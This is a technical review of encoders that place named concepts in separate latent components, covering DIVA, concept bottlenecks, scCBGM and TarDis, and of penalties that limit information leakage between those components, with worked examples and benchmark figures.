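Hospitals stain and scan tissue in different ways, so a classifier trained on images from some hospitals may fail at a new one. Ilse, Tomczak and colleagues (2019), in *DIVA*, treat each source of data as a domain, and use three parallel encoders to keep the domain apart from the class that a doctor cares about. The encoders compute a domain component z_d, a class component z_y and a residual component z_x. With domain label d and class label y, training maximises

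"DIVA: Domain Invariant Variational Autoencoders" trains three separate encoders, which map an input x to a latent z_d for its domain d, a latent z_y for its class y, and a latent z_x for the remaining variation. The encoders are trained jointly with a decoder and two classifiers to maximize E[log p(x|z_d, z_x, z_y)] − β KL(q(z_d|x) ‖ p(z_d|d)) − β KL(q(z_y|x) ‖ p(z_y|y)) − β KL(q(z_x|x) ‖ p(z_x)) + α_d E[log q(d|z_d)] + α_y E[log q(y|z_y)]. The first term rewards reconstructing x from all three latents. The KL terms, weighted by β, penalize each encoder's distribution for diverging from its prior, which depends on the label d for z_d and the label y for z_y. The last two terms, weighted by α_d and α_y, reward predicting d from z_d and y from z_y, which encourages each of these latents to encode its named concept.

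The first term rewards reconstruction from all three components. The priors p(z_d|d) and p(z_y|y) are Gaussians whose means and variances the model learns for each label, much like the Gaussians for colour names in the Conceptual VAE. The residual has a standard normal prior. The last two terms each train a small classifier, the first to predict the domain from z_d and the second to predict the class from z_y.

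For the first test, Ilse and colleagues took 100 images of each of the ten digits and rotated them to make six domains, from 0 to 75 degrees. They trained on five angles and tested on the sixth. On average, DIVA classified 97.2% of the test digits correctly, compared with 95.8% for the best of four earlier methods. A VAE with the same two classifiers but one undivided code reached 93.9%. DIVA's lead over the undivided VAE was widest at the ends of the range. At 75 degrees, DIVA scored 93.0% and the undivided VAE 84.0%.

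This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate encoders, because the undivided VAE also lacked the priors that depend on the labels. Its code had to predict both the angle and the digit, so the digit classifier could use information about the angle. Ilse and colleagues mention that DIVA generalised worse when its three encoders shared parameters. This is more direct evidence for separate encoders, but they give no figures.

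When they gave each component only two dimensions and plotted them, z_d formed five clusters, one for each angle, and z_y formed ten, one for each digit. The residual component varied with line thickness and digit width, but its first dimension also correlated with the angle, so some information about the domain had leaked into the residual even though the angle had its own encoder, prior and classifier.

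The second test used 5,922 images of red blood cells from ten patients, with some of the cells infected with malaria. Ilse and colleagues treated each patient as a domain, because stain colour varies between patients. When they decoded one component at a time, z_d produced the colour of the cell, z_x its shape and z_y the location of the parasite. They also trained new classifiers to detect infection from each component and tested them on a patient left out of training. Averaged over the ten patients, accuracy was 93.0% from z_y, 85.6% from z_d and 81.6% from z_x, compared with 88.0% from always guessing the more common class.

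The low scores for z_d and z_x suggest little leakage, but accuracy can miss leakage when one class makes up 88% of the data. A component could contain some information about infection without raising a classifier's accuracy above 88%. Knowing how well z_y predicts the patient would be more useful for a classifier meant for new patients.

DIVA's benefit on the main task was small. Its average area under the ROC curve (50 for guessing, 100 for perfect ranking) was 95.8, compared with 95.2 for an ordinary classifier, and both had a standard error of 1.6. DIVA can also learn from images without class labels. In one test on digits rotated by 75 degrees, adding unlabelled digits rotated by 60 degrees raised accuracy from 73.8% to 80.6%.

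### Encoders for concepts named in words

DIVA needs a label for every domain and most classes. *Language-Informed Visual Concept Learning* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gets its labels from a model that answers questions about images. The user names a few axes, such as category, colour and material, and each axis gets its own encoder. The design falls between the two wirings. The encoders have separate weights, but all of them receive features from CLIP, the pretrained image and text network. These features are activations from each of CLIP's layers rather than one compressed code.

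The decoder is DeepFloyd, a text-to-image model with frozen weights. It turns each word of a prompt into a vector. Each encoder outputs a vector of the same length, which replaces a word in a template such as "a photo of … with … color and … material". The reconstruction loss measures the model's error in predicting random noise added to the image, given the completed template. This error is lower when the vectors describe the image better.

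Lee and colleagues found that this loss alone did not keep the axes apart. The category vector for a picture of red berries also contained the colour red, so combining it with "orange" did not produce orange berries. They therefore ask BLIP-2, the question-answering model, "what is the color of the object in the image" and add the loss

‖fₖ(x) − eₖ‖²,

where fₖ(x) is the encoder's output for axis k and eₖ is the text embedding of BLIP-2's answer. The weight on this loss is only 0.0001 for category and 0.001 for the other axes. With a large weight, every reddish object would get the vector for "red", and the exact shade would be lost. The loss anchors the vector near the right word, and reconstruction adjusts it from there.

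They trained on generated images of fruit, figurines, furniture, art and clothing, with an average of 669 images per set. Training on one set took about 12 hours on one consumer graphics card. To test the encoders, they changed one axis with a word and kept the others from the image. Twenty people ranked the results by realism and by how well they followed the instruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the method scored 0.968 for changes of category, compared with 0.448 for the best alternative, and 0.840 for changes of colour, compared with 0.648 for the best alternative.

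The differences were much smaller on an automatic score that uses CLIP to measure how well an image matches its intended description. A baseline that described the image in words and generated a new one from the description scored slightly higher than the concept encoders for changes of category (0.313 against 0.308) and slightly lower for changes of colour (0.287 against 0.302). Without the anchor loss, the concept encoders' scores fell to 0.268 and 0.263. These edits appear to start from training images, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the method edits new ones. For concepts not seen in training, Lee and colleagues adjust the encoders for about 600 steps on the new image, using only the reconstruction loss.

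The template does not include a residual component. During training, the decoder gets some of the content outside the named concepts from the noisy image, but very little of it is visible at high noise levels. Storing background or pose in one of the named vectors lowers the loss at those levels, so training favors encoders that do this.

### Product manifold projection: small read-outs from a shared code

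*Learning disentangled representations via product manifold projection* (Fumero, Cosmo and colleagues, 2021) uses the shared-code wiring and trains it on pairs of images that differ in one factor, without labels for which factor differs. If images vary in two independent ways, the set of all images resembles a surface such as a torus, which is the product of two circles. Each point on the torus has a position on each circle, and changing one factor moves the point along only one circle. The network learns a projection for each factor.

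An encoder f computes a shared code, which has ten dimensions in most experiments. Ten projectors, P₁ to P₁₀, each turn this code into a component sᵢ, which also has ten dimensions. The decoder g receives the sum of the components. Each projector has only two layers, but the nonlinear step between them lets it undo some curved mixing that a rotation couldn't. The loss has five terms.

The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between x and g(s₁ + … + s₁₀).

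The sparsity loss makes adding the components equivalent to placing them side by side. It is

Σᵢ ‖sᵢ ⊙ Σⱼ≠ᵢ sⱼ‖₁,

where ⊙ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. If s₁ = (2, 0, 0) and s₂ = (0, 1, 3), the loss is zero, and their sum (2, 1, 3) keeps both intact. If s₁ were (2, 1, 0), the two would overlap in the second coordinate and the loss would be 2. To see that zero loss rules out any overlap, let S be the sum of all components at one coordinate. Each component's value there must be either 0 or S. If m of them equal a nonzero S, they add up to mS, so m has to be 1. The model can therefore choose how many coordinates each component uses. The argument applies to one image at a time, so it doesn't strictly force a component to use the same coordinates for every image.

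The distance loss uses the pairs. For each component, let δᵢ be the distance between the two images' values, scaled by the typical length of that component. The model guesses that the component with the largest δᵢ contains the factor that changed. The loss is

Σᵢ [(1 − αᵢ) δᵢ² + αᵢ max(m − δᵢ, 0)²],

where αᵢ is 1 for the chosen component and 0 for the rest, and m is a fixed margin. It pulls the other components together and pushes the chosen one apart until its distance reaches m. With three components, distances of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2 and a margin of 1, the loss is 0.4² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.21. If the pairs came with labels for the factor that changed, the model wouldn't have to guess, and each component would have a name from the start. Otherwise a person must name the components afterwards.

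The consistency loss is a swap test run during training. It combines sᵢ from the first image with all the other components from the second, decodes the result into an image, encodes that image and penalizes any change in component i. Because the loss is computed with the model's own encoder, a low value doesn't guarantee that a person would see the intended change.

The regularization loss penalizes the model for using some components more often than others over a batch. Without it, one component could capture several factors early in training.

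Reconstruction is the only loss for the first 20% of training, because distances in the code mean little until the code has some structure. The regularisation, distance and consistency losses then start one after another, and the regularisation loss fades out as the consistency loss grows. The shared encoder keeps changing throughout. Fumero and colleagues warn that freezing it after the first phase could leave a code that the projectors can't separate. Adding read-outs to a frozen autoencoder carries the same risk.

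Ada-GVAE, the method from *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, is the fairest comparison because it learns from the same kind of pairs but gives each factor a single dimension. The table shows medians in percent. DCI disentanglement is high if each dimension helps predict only one factor.

| Dataset | DCI: β-VAE | DCI: Ada-GVAE | DCI: projection | MIG: β-VAE | MIG: Ada-GVAE | MIG: projection |
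|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 58.8 | 94.6 | 99.0 | 22.0 | 56.2 | 63.7 |
| dSprites | 18.6 | 47.9 | 49.7 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 25.7 |
| Cars3D (rendered cars) | 22.5 | 54.0 | 48.9 | 8.8 | 15.0 | 25.9 |
| SmallNORB | 28.0 | 33.8 | 49.4 | 21.4 | 25.6 | 25.8 |

The projectors and Ada-GVAE score similarly on dSprites, and DCI and MIG rank them differently on Cars3D. Averaged over the four datasets, DCI is 32 for the β-VAE, 58 for Ada-GVAE and 62 for the projectors, and MIG is 16, 31 and 35, respectively. Most of the average gain over the β-VAE therefore probably comes from the pairs, although the projectors' DCI on SmallNORB is well above that of both other methods.

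The advantage of multidimensional components is easier to see on FAUST, a set of 100 body scans of ten people in ten poses. One number can't describe either pose or body shape well. With two components, enlarging the code from 2 to 16 dimensions halved the reconstruction error, from 0.0026 to 0.0013, while a version of MIG for multidimensional components stayed at about 10%. This low score means the components still overlapped heavily or missed much of the information.

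The network can also leave components unused. In one run on Shapes3D, which has six factors, six of the ten components varied and the other four collapsed to a constant.

### scCBGM: known concepts and an unknown rest

Biologists can measure the activity of thousands of genes in a single cell, but they can't measure the same cell again after giving it a drug. *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing* (Andersson, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) introduced scCBGM to predict what that cell would have looked like after the drug. An encoder computes a 128-dimensional code z, which two networks share. One network predicts the values ĉ of all the known concepts, such as cell type and treatment, and the other computes a 128-dimensional residual u. Each known concept therefore has its own output but not its own encoder.

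Each concept is a single number, such as 1 for a treated cell or a drug dose scaled to between 0 and 1. To edit a cell, one encodes it, changes the concept's number, keeps u the same and decodes the result. A single number among 128 other inputs could easily have little effect on the decoder, so Andersson and colleagues feed ĉ into every layer of the decoder instead of only the first.

The loss is the sum of the reconstruction error, the error in the predicted concepts, a KL term with weight 0.00001, and a penalty on the covariance between ĉ and u. For each cell, the concept error includes only the concepts labeled for that cell.

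The main test used 24,264 immune cells, some exposed to the signalling protein interferon-β. For each of 14 subtypes, Andersson and colleagues removed the exposed cells from training, edited the unexposed ones and compared the results with the real exposed cells. The score is the distance between the predicted and real populations, divided by the distance from the real population to the most similar one in the training data. A score below 1 means editing did better than picking an existing population.

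scCBGM scored below 1 in four of seven groups of cells, including 0.11 for B cells and 0.17 for both kinds of T cell. An earlier concept bottleneck generative model scored below 1 only for B cells, at 0.90. For the other three groups, scCBGM's scores ranged from 1.17 to 1.85. A second generative model that received ĉ and u as inputs lowered the score for natural killer cells from 1.17 to 0.08, but the same kind of generative model did equally well there with only the concept labels.

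The scores compare populations, so they don't measure whether the model predicted each cell correctly. Synthetic data makes it possible to check this, because the simulation can produce the same cell with and without a concept. On the first synthetic dataset, scCBGM had a squared error of 0.039, no better than an earlier method that matches cells to existing ones. The second generative model had an error of 0.0031 with the concept labels alone and 0.0025 with scCBGM's components. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the second model, and the components added a smaller one.

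To check for leakage, Andersson and colleagues trained a linear classifier on u to detect exposure to interferon. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. When they left exposure out of the known concepts, so that u had to encode it, the area rose to 0.999. With exposure included, then, u held little linear information about it, and a covariance penalty removes that same kind of information. A nonlinear classifier might find more.

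The evidence for feeding ĉ into every decoder layer is mixed. On the immune cells, it improved the scores for 10 of the 14 subtypes but made the average slightly worse (0.60 against 0.56), mainly because of natural killer cells and one monocyte subtype.

### What each additional concept costs

The layer sizes that Fumero and colleagues publish make it possible to compare the two wirings directly. Their image encoder takes 64 × 64 colour images and has four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones:

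1,568 + 16,416 + 32,832 + 65,600 + 262,400 + 2,570 = 381,386 parameters.

A projector has two layers, each with 10 × 10 weights and 10 biases, or 220 parameters in total. For k concepts, parallel encoders with 381,386 parameters each would need 381,386 × k parameters, while a shared encoder with one projector per concept needs 381,386 + 220 × k.

| Concepts | Parallel encoders | Shared encoder and projectors |
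|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,144,158 | 382,046 |
| 10 | 3,813,860 | 383,586 |
| 100 | 38,138,600 | 403,386 |

Running time grows similarly, because every image must pass through every encoder. This is manageable for DIVA's three components, but 100 concepts would require nearly 100 times as many encoder parameters as the shared wiring.

The decoder adds 448,131 parameters under either wiring if it receives the sum of the components. If it receives them side by side, each additional ten-dimensional component adds 2,560 weights to its first layer, more than ten times as many as the projector has. In scCBGM, each additional concept adds 1,024 weights to each of the four decoder layers. On synthetic cells, that model's error rose by only about 1% when the number of concepts went from 5 to 250.

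Using a separate encoder for each concept is harder to justify when the models are large. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Language-Grounded Visual Concept Learning*, consider one encoder per axis infeasible for ordinary photographs, whose axes range from eye colour to dog breed. They use a single encoder that receives the image and the names of the axes and returns one component for each name, so a new axis needs no new parameters. A vision-language model lists the axes that apply to each image.

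Photographs edited with this single encoder matched the intended edits slightly better than those edited with the separate encoders of Lee and colleagues. The CLIP scores were 0.239 against 0.226 for faces, 0.272 against 0.270 for dogs, and 0.271 against 0.268 for cats. Jung and colleagues also replaced the anchor loss with one applied to images decoded from swapped components, so the gain may not come from the encoder. The result still suggests that a shared set of weights can produce a separate component for each concept.

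### Why separate encoders do not separate information

An encoder for colour receives the whole image, and nothing in its structure stops it from computing size as well. A read-out from a shared code can also compute size, because the code has to contain everything the decoder needs. A very small read-out may be unable to extract some of that information, but its small size limits how complicated its output can be, not which concept the output represents.

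Labels don't solve the problem on their own, because the concept loss ensures that a component contains enough information about its concept but doesn't limit what else it contains. Suppose the colour component has two dimensions, colour s₁ and size s₂, and the size component also contains s₂. A classifier can read the colour perfectly from the first component and the size perfectly from the second, so both concept losses are at their minimum. The decoder can also reconstruct every image. But if it uses the copy of the size in the colour component, swapping the colour components of two objects also swaps their sizes.

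With one dimension per component and no labels, the encoders can still learn the 45-degree code. In the extreme case, one component holds all the information and the decoder ignores the rest. Jung and colleagues point out that this can happen even when training checks that recombined components can be recovered after decoding and re-encoding, unless the decoder's structure prevents it.

Reconstruction error can't reveal any of this. Kůr and colleagues prove that if a classifier's output changes by at most L times the change in its hidden layer, then replacing that layer with its reconstruction changes the output by at most L times the reconstruction error. This bound applies to the components jointly, regardless of how information is divided among them.

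Reconstruction can even cause leakage. *Omni-Attribute* trains on pairs of images that share several attributes and gives its encoder the names of all of them. When the researchers left out any one shared attribute, the encoder began to encode the entire image, probably because the decoder still had to reproduce the missing attribute and could only get it through the components for the others.

The clearest evidence comes from removing scCBGM's covariance penalty while keeping its read-outs. Without the penalty, u can also contain whether a cell was exposed to interferon, and the decoder can rely on that copy, so changing the concept's value has little effect. On the immune cells, the average score worsened from 0.60 to 3.68. In the version that feeds ĉ only into the decoder's first layer, it worsened from 0.56 to 4.04, a much worse result than picking the most similar population already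 in the training data.

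## Keeping each concept's information in its own component

scCBGM's results without its covariance penalty showed how much damage leakage can do even when every concept has labels and its own read-out. The clearest demonstration of how information ends up in the wrong place uses no images, only strings of zeros and ones.

### Digits hidden in a prescribed code

In the *Distilled Representations* research agenda, Cunningham trained an autoencoder on binary strings of 2n digits, with a latent code of only n numbers. The loss combined the reconstruction error for all 2n digits with a representation loss that penalized the gap between each latent number and the matching digit in the first half of the string. No latent number was assigned to the second half. The autoencoder learned to keep each latent number close to its matching digit and to store the second half in small deviations from those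 values.

For example, an autoencoder might encode a string of two binary digits as a single number that should equal the first digit. The encoder can also store the second digit in that number by outputting 0.95 for "10", 1.05 for "11", −0.05 for "00" and 0.05 for "01". The decoder rounds the number to get the first digit and checks whether the number is above or below the rounded value to get the second. The deviation adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the representation loss. Without it, the decoder could do no better than guess 0.5 for the second digit, with a squared error of 0.25, which is a hundred times as large. Someone inspecting the code would see only numbers close to 0 and 1.

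Cunningham's remedy has three steps:

1. Train eight autoencoders separately on the same task.
2. Keep their decoders and freeze them.
3. Train a new encoder from scratch, decoding each batch with one of the eight decoders, chosen at random.

All the decoders interpret the first half the same way, because the representation loss prescribes it. But one decoder may turn 1.05 into "11" and another into "10", so no deviation works for all of them. The new encoder quickly learned to transmit the first half and mostly failed to transmit the second. Its error on the second half was higher than it would have been from always guessing 0.5. Cunningham calls this strange, but frozen decoders could cause it by giving confident answers to deviations that no longer mean anything. A confident answer that is right half the time has an average squared error of 0.5 per digit, compared with 0.25 for guessing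 0.5.

The method also worked when the representation loss applied to fewer than one in 50 examples. However, Cunningham lists several limits. Many configurations failed, such as those with weak encoders, and the method always requires training several autoencoders. The new encoder may still vary its output with the second half, even though the decoders can't use the variation. Most importantly, the method assumes that separate autoencoders hide information in different ways.

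Cunningham tested this assumption in *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck* with classifiers for photographs of 200 bird species. Each classifier first predicted 109 features, such as a spotted wing, and then used only those predictions to identify the species. Training the two stages one after the other gave about 40% accuracy, and training them jointly gave about 70%. When Cunningham replaced the predicted features with human labels, accuracy fell to about 15% for the jointly trained model and 30% for the one trained in stages. Much of the joint model's advantage therefore came from information in its predictions beyond the features they were supposed to represent.

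Two jointly trained models encoded this hidden information so similarly that each could use the other's feature values with little loss, so mixing their stages at random would not remove the information. The similarity probably came from their shared pretraining, because two models trained from scratch didn't have it, though they were also much less accurate. Random mixing may therefore fail for any encoders that start from the same pretrained network.

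### The causes of leakage

*Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2025) identifies four main causes in models that predict a task from concepts, and they carry over to autoencoders if we put the decoder in place of the task classifier:

- The concept representation can hold more than the concept needs. A real number has room for much more than one binary digit.
- The list of concepts is incomplete, so needed information has no place of its own, like the second half of Cunningham's strings.
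- The final part of the model has the wrong form. For example, a linear classifier can't detect that exactly one of two concepts is present, so training may push that combination into the concept values.
- The concept supervision is too weak compared with the other losses.

Correlated data is a fifth problem. If one hospital's camera gives images a different hue and that hospital treats mostly one ethnic group, a model can predict ethnicity more easily from hue than from the anatomy of the eye.

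Accurate concept predictions don't rule out leakage, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* also stresses. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that natural ways of reducing leakage did not fully work. Most methods therefore add a penalty on the information that components share.

### Adversaries

Suppose component z_A should encode concept A and exclude concept B. An adversary is a classifier that learns to predict B from z_A, while the encoder learns to make it fail. The encoder minimises

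CE_A − λ CE_B,

where CE_A and CE_B are the cross-entropy losses for predicting A and B, and the adversary minimises CE_B. A gradient reversal layer lets both train in one pass. It passes z_A to the adversary unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on its way back to the encoder.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared an adversary with three other penalties. In each of their three training sets, two yes-or-no labels agreed in 95% of the images. The label pairs were low or high digits and thin or thick strokes; fluid around the lungs and the patient's sex; and deposits in the retina and an artificial image filter. The encoder had a two-dimensional component for each label, except in the adversary's version, which had a single code. To measure leakage, they used a nearest-neighbour classifier to predict the second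 label from the first label's component, on test images in which the labels were unrelated. An accuracy near 50% means little leakage. "Rebalanced" means they repeated images with rare label combinations until the labels were uncorrelated in training.

| Penalty | Digits | X-rays | Retinal scans | Digits, rebalanced | X-rays, rebalanced | Retinal scans, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 85 | 84 | 84 | 67 | 80 |
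| Adversary | 59 | 69 | 76 | 55 | 61 | 65 |
| Distance correlation | 64 | 76 | 77 | 52 | 54 | 55 |
| Mutual information (MINE) | 48 | 52 | 53 | 52 | 50 | 54 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 72 | 82 | 88 | 98 | 60 | 96 |

The adversary reduced leakage but left much of it, especially in the retinal scans. An adversary can remove only information that its classifier detects. The classifiers in this benchmark were linear, so a nearest-neighbour classifier could find patterns they missed. A stronger adversary would detect more but would be harder to balance with the encoder. The number of adversaries also grows quickly with the number of components, since covering every ordered pair of ten components takes 90 adversaries.

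### Distance correlation and the retinal images

Distance correlation needs no second network. It asks whether examples that are far apart in one component also tend to be far apart in the other. For a batch of n examples:

1. Compute the distance between every two examples in z_A, and separately in z_B.
2. From each entry, subtract the means of its row and column and add the mean of the whole matrix. Call the results P and Q.
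3. Compute dCov²(z_A, z_B) = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ PᵢⱼQᵢⱼ.
4. Divide: dCor = dCov(z_A, z_B) / √(dCov(z_A, z_A) · dCov(z_B, z_B)).

Distance correlation, when computed from the full distributions rather than a sample, lies between 0 and 1 and is zero only if the components are independent. Suppose z_A is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and z_B is its square. Their covariance is zero, so a covariance penalty would not detect the dependence, but their distance correlation is 0.56.

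*Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models* (Müller, Koch and colleagues, 2024) applied this penalty to 75,989 photographs of the back of the eye, taken from 24,336 patients with 14 types of camera. In the first test, an encoder computed a four-dimensional component for the patient's age and a 12-dimensional one for the camera. When the encoder was trained with label losses alone, a classifier identified the camera from the age component with an accuracy 28 percentage points above chance, compared with 45 points from the camera component.

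Leakage was worse when the first component was meant for ethnicity. The accuracy of predicting the camera from that component was then 44 points above chance, while the accuracy of predicting ethnicity was only 8 or 9 points above chance from either component. Most of the patients (71%) were Latin American, so the model could do well on the ethnicity labels without learning much about ethnicity. Adding the distance correlation penalty reduced the leakage in both tests and preserved each component's accuracy on its own label.

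They also built a generative model with a third component of 16 dimensions for the patient's identity, which serves as the residual. This model leaked less information between its components even before they added the penalty. The penalty lowered the accuracy of predicting the camera from the ethnicity component by another 7 points, and from the identity component by 5. But images of Indian patients and images from one Canon camera still fell in the same clusters of the ethnicity component.

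The penalty works less well with small batches or large components. Batches of 8 or 64 images left more camera information in the age component than larger batches did. Leakage also rose when Müller, Koch and colleagues made both components four times as large but kept the batch at 512. With few examples and many dimensions, the estimated distance correlation is well above zero even for independent components, so its gradient is an unreliable training signal.

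The table also shows that distance correlation left more leakage than the adversary did on strongly correlated data, but very little after rebalancing.

Maximum mean discrepancy did badly because the benchmark's formula measures whether z_A and z_B have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. A z_B that exactly copies z_A therefore satisfies the penalty. Testing independence would require comparing real pairs (z_A, z_B) with pairs shuffled across the batch.

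### Total correlation between groups

β-TCVAE's penalty treats every dimension as a separate factor, which doesn't suit concepts that need several dimensions. The group version is

β KL(q(z) ‖ ∏_g q(z_g)),

where z_g is a whole component. Dimensions within a component may depend on one another, but the components should be independent. For two components, this divergence is exactly their mutual information.

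Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex*, use this penalty in MIG-Vis, a VAE whose input is brain activity. They used recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques looking at 5,760 images of objects. The code has four components of six dimensions each. Labels for the object's rotation supervise the first component, and labels for its category supervise the second. The other two have no labels.

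The separation slightly reduced the variance explained, from 78.6% with a standard VAE to 76.6% for one animal's activity, and from 83.7% to 81.9% for the other's. Removing only the group penalty raised the explained variance by 0.7 and 0.4 points, about as much as it varied between runs.

Wang and colleagues tested what each component held by changing it and having a diffusion model generate an image that matched the new code. Changing the first component rotated the object without changing its category, and changing the second turned a face into a strawberry. The third component mostly altered the details of faces and strawberries, and the fourth those of cars and tables. The comparisons between sets of images don't show how much of the separation the penalty caused, because they vary how the images were generated, not whether the VAE had the penalty.

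The labels probably matter a lot here, because the group penalty, like ordinary total correlation, can't rule out mixtures of Gaussian components. The two components without labels both encode details within categories, and neither has an obvious name.

### Bounds on mutual information

Mutual information is zero only for independent components, but nobody can compute it exactly for the codes of a neural network. MINE, the method with the least leakage on the original data in the table, uses a lower bound:

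I(z_A; z_B) ≥ E_joint[T] − log E_shuffled[exp(T)].

T is a network that takes both components as input. The first average is over real pairs and the second over shuffled pairs. Training T raises the bound, and training the encoder lowers it.

The encoder can lower the bound by making T inaccurate while the true mutual information stays high. Müller, Koch and colleagues therefore consider lower bounds unsuitable for this purpose. The later benchmark suggests that the problem is manageable if T stays accurate as the encoder changes. Müller and Berens updated T on many further batches after each encoder update. This worked well, but training took many times more passes through the data.

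An upper bound seems safer, since pushing it down must eventually push down the true value. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, use one called CLUB to separate the named concepts c from a residual r:

E_joint[log q(r|c)] − E_shuffled[log q(r|c)].

Here q is a network that learns to predict the residual from the concepts. If q does better on real pairs of concepts and residuals than on shuffled ones, the residual shares information with the concepts. The gap between the two is an upper bound on that shared information only if q is accurate. Suppose the residual r equals c², where the concept c is distributed symmetrically around zero, and q predicts r with a Gaussian whose mean is a linear function of c. The best such prediction ignores c, so the estimate is zero even though c determines r.

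Zabounidis and colleagues also describe a penalty that takes less compute, the sum of squared covariances between concept i and residual dimension j. Their printed formula includes only the terms where i and j differ. Taken literally, it would let the first residual dimension copy the first concept without being penalized, so the sum should include every term.

Another approach limits the total information a component can hold. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) penalizes the mutual information between the input and the concept layer while preserving what the task needs. This removes the spare capacity that Cunningham's autoencoder used. The KL term of a VAE has a similar effect, because a deviation of 0.05 is hard to detect under noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. However, a limit on total information doesn't distinguish leaked information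 from useful detail, such as the exact shade of a colour.

### Swapped components

The penalties so far compare codes with one another and don't depend on what the decoder does with them. Swapping tests the decoder directly. Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training*, split an image's code into a class component s and a residual r. Each training step uses two images of the same class, x₁ and x₁′, and an image x₂ of another class:

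1. Decode r₁ with the class component of x₁′ and compare the result with x₁. This discourages s from storing anything that differs within a class, such as pose.
2. Decode r₁ with s₂. No real image shows the correct result, so a discriminator that receives the label of x₂ estimates whether the output is a real image of that class.

The second step adds λ[log D(x, y) + log(1 − D(x̂, y))] to the usual VAE loss. Here D is the discriminator's estimate, x is a real image, x̂ is the swapped image and y is the class label. The discriminator maximises this term and the autoencoder minimises it. If r₁ determined the class of the output, the swapped image would show the wrong class and the discriminator would reject it.

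On game characters, toys and faces, a classifier predicting the class from r had error rates of 59.8%, 79.9% and 96.4%, almost the same as guessing (60.7%, 80.0% and 96.4%). When predicting from s, the error rates were 5.2%, 13.5% and 0.1%. The toy images were of lower quality, perhaps because the training data had only 25 objects. The discriminator checks that the image is realistic and has the right class, but not that it kept the first image's pose.

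The swap check in product manifold projection relies on the model's own encoder, so small deviations like those in Cunningham's strings could also pass it. A separately trained classifier is a more reliable check.

### TarDis: opposite losses on two parts of the code

TarDis applies a related idea to pairs of codes, without decoding swapped ones. Inecik, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *TarDis*, designed it for gene activity in single cells, where the data also reflects the donor, the laboratory and the drug dose. Each of these properties has a reserved component, usually of eight dimensions, and a 24-dimensional residual holds the rest. For each cell and each property, the model draws one other cell with the same value and one with a different value. In one of their main tests, the losses for a property k amount to

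10 d(z_k, z_k⁺) − 100 d(z_k, z_k⁻) + 10 d(r, r⁻) − 100 d(r, r⁺),

where d is the mean squared difference, + marks the cell with the same value and − the cell with a different one. In the reserved component, cells with the same value move together and the others move apart. In the residual, the directions are reversed, to cancel any grouping by that property.

The residual's two terms can remove a difference in means between groups, but not a difference in variances. Suppose two equally common groups, healthy and diseased cells, have residuals with variances V₁ and V₂ and means that differ by Δ. In one dimension, the average squared distance is V₁ + V₂ within groups and V₁ + V₂ + Δ² between them, so the two terms add up to 10Δ² − 90(V₁ + V₂). Minimising this sum brings the means together, but it also rewards spreading the codes out, which the VAE's KL term has to limit. Nothing penalises a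 difference between V₁ and V₂, so the residual could still reveal the disease through how widely its values vary. Inecik and colleagues recognise that squared distances neglect variances, and also describe a version based on KL divergence, which compares both means and variances.

On 19,053 mouse liver cells from a malaria study, TarDis scored nearly 0.9 on a version of the mutual information gap, above all the earlier methods in the comparison. The advantage was smaller on 841,922 cells from human embryos, where the aim was to remove technical differences but keep biological ones. TarDis scored 0.637 overall, against 0.629 for scANVI, an earlier model that also learns from cell-type labels. TarDis was better at removing technical differences (0.627 against 0.523) but worse at preserving biological ones (0.643 against 0.701).

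For a continuous property such as drug dose, TarDis drops the losses on cells with equal values and weights the others by the difference in value. The resulting components placed doses in order. With three properties, training took about 1.8 times as long as training an ordinary VAE for such data.

### When a strong penalty erases a concept

Forcing the components for correlated concepts to be independent makes the code less accurate. The 1,000 portraits include 450 long-haired and 50 short-haired women, and 50 long-haired and 450 short-haired men. Suppose the gender component is perfect and the hair component must be independent of it. The hair component then has to indicate "long" equally often for women and men. If it does so for half of each group, it can be right for at most 300 women (250 long-haired and 50 short-haired) and 300 men, or 600 of the 1,000 portraits. No other proportion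 gives a higher total.

Even if the components are independent, the decoder might combine them in a way that mixes concepts. For example, a component could record whether someone's hair length is unusual for their gender, which is true of 10% of women and 10% of men. This component would be independent of gender, so the penalty would be zero. Reconstruction would also be perfect, because the two components together determine hair length exactly. But changing the gender component of a long-haired woman would also give her short hair.

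When the separation penalty is weighted too heavily, the penalty typically keeps falling during training while a component's accuracy on its own concept also falls. In the retinal study, age accuracy dropped to less than 10 points above chance once the weight on distance correlation reached 2, whereas a weight of 0.5 worked well. It is best to start with a low weight, raise it slowly and stop when a component's accuracy on its own concept begins to drop.

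Changing the data often works better than changing the weight. Müller and Berens tested models on X-rays in which they had reversed the usual correlation. The area under the ROC curve for detecting fluid was 49 with distance correlation alone, 84 with rebalanced data alone and 85 with both. But rebalancing alone left much more information about sex in the fluid component (sex could be predicted from it with 67% accuracy, against 54% with both), which matters to anyone who wants to edit or interpret that component.

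Rebalancing repeats the rare images, so a network may memorise them. In the portraits, each rare image would have to appear nine times as often. An alternative is to apply the penalty within groups that share a label. For example, the hair component should not predict gender among long-haired people. An accurate hair component can satisfy this condition even when hair length and gender are correlated overall.

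These methods still need varied data. Inecik and colleagues note, for example, that TarDis can't separate the effect of age from that of the donor without several donors of different ages.

### When the residual takes over

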